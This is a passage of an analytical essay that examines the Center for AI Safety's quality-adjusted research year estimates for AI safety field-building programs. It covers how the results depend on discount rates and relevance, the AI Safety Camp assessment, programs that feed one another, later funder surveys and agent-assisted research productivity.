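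Finally, the reader noticed that the code divides by 400 attendees although the model's average attendance is about 312, and suspected that one of the numbers was wrong. They may both be right, if 400 people came to the real event and 312 is a forecast for a similar one. If one is wrong, correcting it would raise the social's estimated benefit by 28%, to about 190 QARYs. Dividing by 312 would increase the benefit per attendee, and raising the average attendance to 400 would increase the number of attendees. Nobody from CAIS answered the reader's questions in the thread.

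## How far the results depend on the assumptions

### The discount rate

The 20% discount rate lowers the totals more than anything else in the models. CAIS based the rate on how research fields grow. New subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so someone who joins a field of 3 people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. For example, CAIS thought that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, might have had 20% more researchers if it had started a year earlier. CAIS also considered a rate of 30% plausible, and said that expecting advanced AI sooner would be a reason for a higher rate.

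Others might argue that the best safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts than anyone had in 2023, which would make later work more valuable. CAIS replied that developers would probably build advanced AI with deep learning, and large language models in particular, so researchers could already study deception and power-seeking in existing systems. It expected work on benchmarks and evaluations to stay useful even if the architecture changed. But it conceded that research on power-seeking and deception would become more relevant once language-model agents were established. Such agents are now established, so by CAIS's reasoning a year of this research in 2026 should count for more than 51% of a year in 2023, which is the value it gets from the discount alone.

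The growth argument also supports a high rate only for a single topic in its early years, but CAIS applies the rate to all topics for 60 years. Exponential growth eventually stops, and new subfields keep appearing. For example, a student who finishes a PhD in 2031 might be one of the first three people in a field that didn't exist in 2023.

CAIS illustrates the disagreement with research that starts in eight years, about when an undergraduate entering their third year would finish a PhD. A year of that research is worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 of a year today if research loses 20% of its value each year, as CAIS assumes, but 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3 years for somebody who thinks it becomes 20% more valuable each year. The two estimates of a new graduate's first year of work differ by a factor of about 26.

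Over a whole career, the discount also depends heavily on when research starts. Sixty years of steady work starting today is worth

∫₀⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt ≈ 1 / ln(1/0.8) ≈ 4.5 years

Each year of delay then reduces the value by another 20%. The table shows this for steady research that continues until 60 years from now.

| Research starts in | Years of research | Worth today (years) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
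| 0 years | 60 | 4.5 | 13-fold |
| 2 years | 58 | 2.9 | 20-fold |
| 4 years | 56 | 1.8 | 31-fold |
| 6 years | 54 | 1.2 | 46-fold |
| 8 years | 52 | 0.75 | 69-fold |

This is why the final stage cuts the estimates for the professional programs only about 14-fold but the estimate for Atlas about 70-fold, which is roughly what the discount alone would do to research that starts in eight years. The match isn't exact because the final stage also allows for lower productivity and for people leaving AI.

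### Which rankings change

The three professional programs rank in the same order at every discount rate CAIS tried, since changing the rate changes their estimated cost-effectiveness by about the same factor. The student programs mostly keep their order too, except for the student group. It ranks first at very high rates, because its PhD students will do research soon, and joint last at very low rates.

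Comparisons between student and professional programs depend more on the assumptions. The figures from before the final stage roughly show the results without any discount, although they also leave out productivity and people leaving AI.

| Program | QARYs per $1 million before the final stage | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | 394,000 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | 47,000 | 3,300 |
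| Undergraduate stipends | 18,000 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 5,500 | 390 |
| Student group | 2,800 | 140 |
| MLSS | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas | 340 | 4.7 |

The stipends go from being slightly less cost-effective than the challenge to more than three times as cost-effective. The workshop and the social remain more cost-effective than every student program.

CAIS also tried negative rates, which make later research more valuable. But a constant negative rate is an odd way to represent the opposing view. If research gained 20% in value every year, work done 60 years from now would count about 56,000 times as much as work done today. People who want to wait for better models probably think the value of research will rise for some years and then fall, which can't be represented with a single rate.

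### Relevance

Disagreements about relevance can change the totals even more. In a test in the student post by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), every participant starts on a topic with a relevance of 0 and has some chance of moving to one with a relevance of 100. The result depends only on that chance multiplied by the new topic's relevance, so a 10% chance of moving to a relevance of 100 counts as much as a 1% chance of moving to a relevance of 1,000. CAIS concluded that two plausible views about relevance could lead to results three orders of magnitude apart. It reached a similar conclusion for the professional programs.

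The best program for a funder to choose can stay the same even when the totals differ a thousandfold. Suppose a funder thinks trojans research is worth no more than adversarial robustness, and gives it a relevance of 1 instead of 10. Under CAIS's other assumptions, the Trojan Detection Challenge's cost-effectiveness would fall from 390 QARYs per $1 million to about 35. But the baseline grants also pay for trojans research, so the grant to a scientist would fall from 170 to 17. The challenge would still be about twice as cost-effective as the grant.

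Disagreement about a topic's relevance changes the comparison more when the topic affects only some of the programs. On one reading of CAIS's code, nearly all of the social's benefit comes from a small chance that one attendee moves to a topic with a relevance of 100. If a funder rated that topic's relevance at 10, the social's estimate would fall from 29,000 QARYs per $1 million to about 3,700, and the challenge's estimate would not change.

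### Smaller shocks

CAIS also tested how much the results depend on what it called "less contentious" inputs. For the student programs, it raised and lowered them by these factors:

| Input | Factor |
|---|---|
| Gap in scientist-equivalence between research scientists and other researchers | 3.2 |
| Fixed labor hours | 1.8 |
| Wages (changed together with labor hours) | 1.3 |
| Other fixed costs | 3.2 |
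| Chance that a graduating student gets a job at a strong research institution | 1.3 |

Of these shocks, only the one to scientist-equivalence changed any student program's cost-effectiveness by a factor of 3.2 or more. It did so only for the student group, probably because it affects how much the group's current PhD students count. CAIS called the results "surprisingly stable (on log scale)".

On that scale, a result can almost triple and still count as stable. Several of the published results differ by much less than that. The student group is estimated at 140 and the grant to a scientist at 170, and the stipends are at 340 and the challenge at 390. The tests are therefore no reason to trust the ranking within either pair.

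The stability also depends partly on how much CAIS changed each assumption. It considered differences of several orders of magnitude in relevance, but changed the chance of getting a research job by only about a third. It isn't obvious that anyone can predict a high school student's chance of becoming a research scientist that precisely.

Among the professional programs, results for the challenge and the workshop were "somewhat stable", but those for the social were less so, because higher labor costs can use up its small budget. If the social's $2,700 in fixed costs is all labor, raising hours and wages by the factors in the table would bring those costs to about $6,400. That is more than its entire $5,200 budget, leaving no money for participants.

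The student tests also change only one kind of assumption at a time, but several could be wrong at once. If four of the numbers that CAIS multiplies together are each off by a factor of about 3, in random directions, the result will typically be off by a factor of about 10. The tests don't vary the assumption that researchers in the baseline grants are ten times as able as average, although the comparison with the baselines depends on it.

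### An outside estimate for AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks with a mentor. Its organizers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess it. Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp, but the investigator, Sam Holton, worked independently.

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up what participants did after the camp, a kind of follow-up that CAIS had recommended but not done. Of 101 people from three past camps, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, they counted 8 who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. They settled on a conversion rate of 5–10%. With about 100 participants a year and an annual budget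 of $60,000 to $300,000, this gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher.

This is better evidence than a practitioner's guess, but it has no control group. The camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, and some of the 8 who became researchers might have done so anyway. In a survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, which gives a much lower rate of 1.6% if none of the non-respondents would have said the same.

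A commenter pointed Holton to the CAIS models, and Holton converted Arb's result into their unit. Assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and produces 10 QARYs, the camp yields 333 QARYs per $1 million. Holton said this seemed similar to CAIS's estimates for MLSS, but the final estimate for MLSS is 19. The stipends are the program with a similar yield, at 340. (MLSS does have a 340 in CAIS's tables, but it is the program's total benefit before the time discount, which may explain the mix-up.)

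Joel Becker replied that 333 was much too high. CAIS counts an engineer as only a tenth of a scientist, and at a 20% discount rate even an endless career is worth only about 5 years of research today. Holton then assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists, ignored the engineers, and counted ten years of work as 4.5:

333 × 0.45 / 2 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1 million

Holton added that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve the estimate again, to roughly 38. Two comments had reduced the estimate by a factor of nearly nine without adding any information about the camp. The figure of 38 is implicitly based on a relevance of 1 for the new researchers' work, and it would be ten times higher if they all worked on topics that CAIS rates at 10.

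### Programs that feed one another

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, a mentorship program for new AI safety researchers, raised a more basic problem in the comments on Arb's assessment. He said that when people go through AI Safety Camp and then MATS, it is often hard to divide the credit between the two programs. One commenter had started in AI safety through the camp, then attended MATS, and then got funding for independent research.

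CAIS's method compares each program with a world in which only that program is missing, so a funder who adds up the results for two programs can count the same person twice. When somebody needs both programs to become a researcher, removing either one would lose that person to the field, so each program counts as adding a whole researcher.

Kidd proposed judging each program by how well it does its own part, and giving more money to whichever stage is limiting the number of new researchers. Holton agreed that cost per researcher can't cleanly compare programs that complement each other. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organizers, rejected the idea of fixed stages. She wrote that people come to the camp at very different points in their careers, and that one person had led a project one year and joined somebody else's the next.

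Kidd also said that much of MATS's value comes from speeding up people who would have entered the field anyway. The QARY can measure this effect, which is large at a 20% discount rate. Starting a 60-year research career two years earlier adds about 1.6 discounted years, more than a third of the whole career's value.

### What happened after 2023

It is hard to tell whether the estimates changed anything at CAIS. MLSS scored poorly, but CAIS had discontinued it before publishing the estimates. A March 2025 copy of CAIS's code has only three commits (saved sets of changes), so CAIS had updated it little or not at all by then. CAIS has continued to work on field-building, which its job posting for a *Head of Public Engagement Communications* lists alongside research and advocacy.

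The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports effective altruism groups and events, linked to the student post in April 2024, when it was looking for a co-founder for a new organization to support AI safety groups. CEA called strengthening these groups "among the most promising fieldbuilding efforts" because they can help people move into high-impact careers and can work with local faculty, research labs and policy groups. It didn't quote any of CAIS's figures. CEA wanted to give many groups non-monetary support, whereas CAIS had estimated the value of spending $350,000 on a single group at a top university.

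Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the main funders of field-building, relies on surveys and career histories. Asya, who works on its capacity-building team, wrote that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2020 and 2023, the team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a program or organization the team was funding among their top four influences. Of 329 people, 82 named university groups, the most common answer, and six named the Atlas Fellowship.

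These survey answers fit CAIS's ranking of student groups above Atlas, but only weakly support it. The survey doesn't take cost into account, and most Atlas participants would have been too young to have a career by 2023. The survey also leaves out people who attended a program and then did something else, so it can't show what share of participants a program influences.

The survey captures effects that QARYs (quality-adjusted research years) don't measure. Asya also collected career histories, including that of Aric, who taught at the Atlas Fellowship and met someone there who later hired him to make videos at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. The CAIS estimate doesn't count this as a benefit of Atlas, because Aric was a teacher there and doesn't do research.

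Asya thinks many people now taking jobs at AI safety organizations would have more impact in capacity-building, but says this comparison is based on intuition rather than a rigorous method.

Newer cost figures exist, but they don't amount to a full estimate. In a comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one reader put $100,000 at four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort, which implies $20,000 to $25,000 per place. To match the stipends' 340 QARYs per $1 million, each place would have to produce about 7 to 8.5 QARYs. Bringing one scientist's work forward by a year would add about 9 QARYs, which is enough, if the topic had a relevance of 10, but only 0.9 if it had a relevance of 1.

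### Research hours when agents do research

A QARY is 2,000 hours of a person's work, and AI agents now do some of that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much they contribute at the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the average researcher's agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. That agent time would raise a scientist's output by 57% if an agent's hour counted as much as an engineer's, and would make it almost seven times as high if an agent's hour counted as much as a scientist's.

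In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests, roughly, that agents make each remaining person 1.7 times as productive. If safety researchers gained as much, an hour of their work in 2026 would be worth about 85% of an hour in 2023, rather than the 51% implied by CAIS's discount rate.
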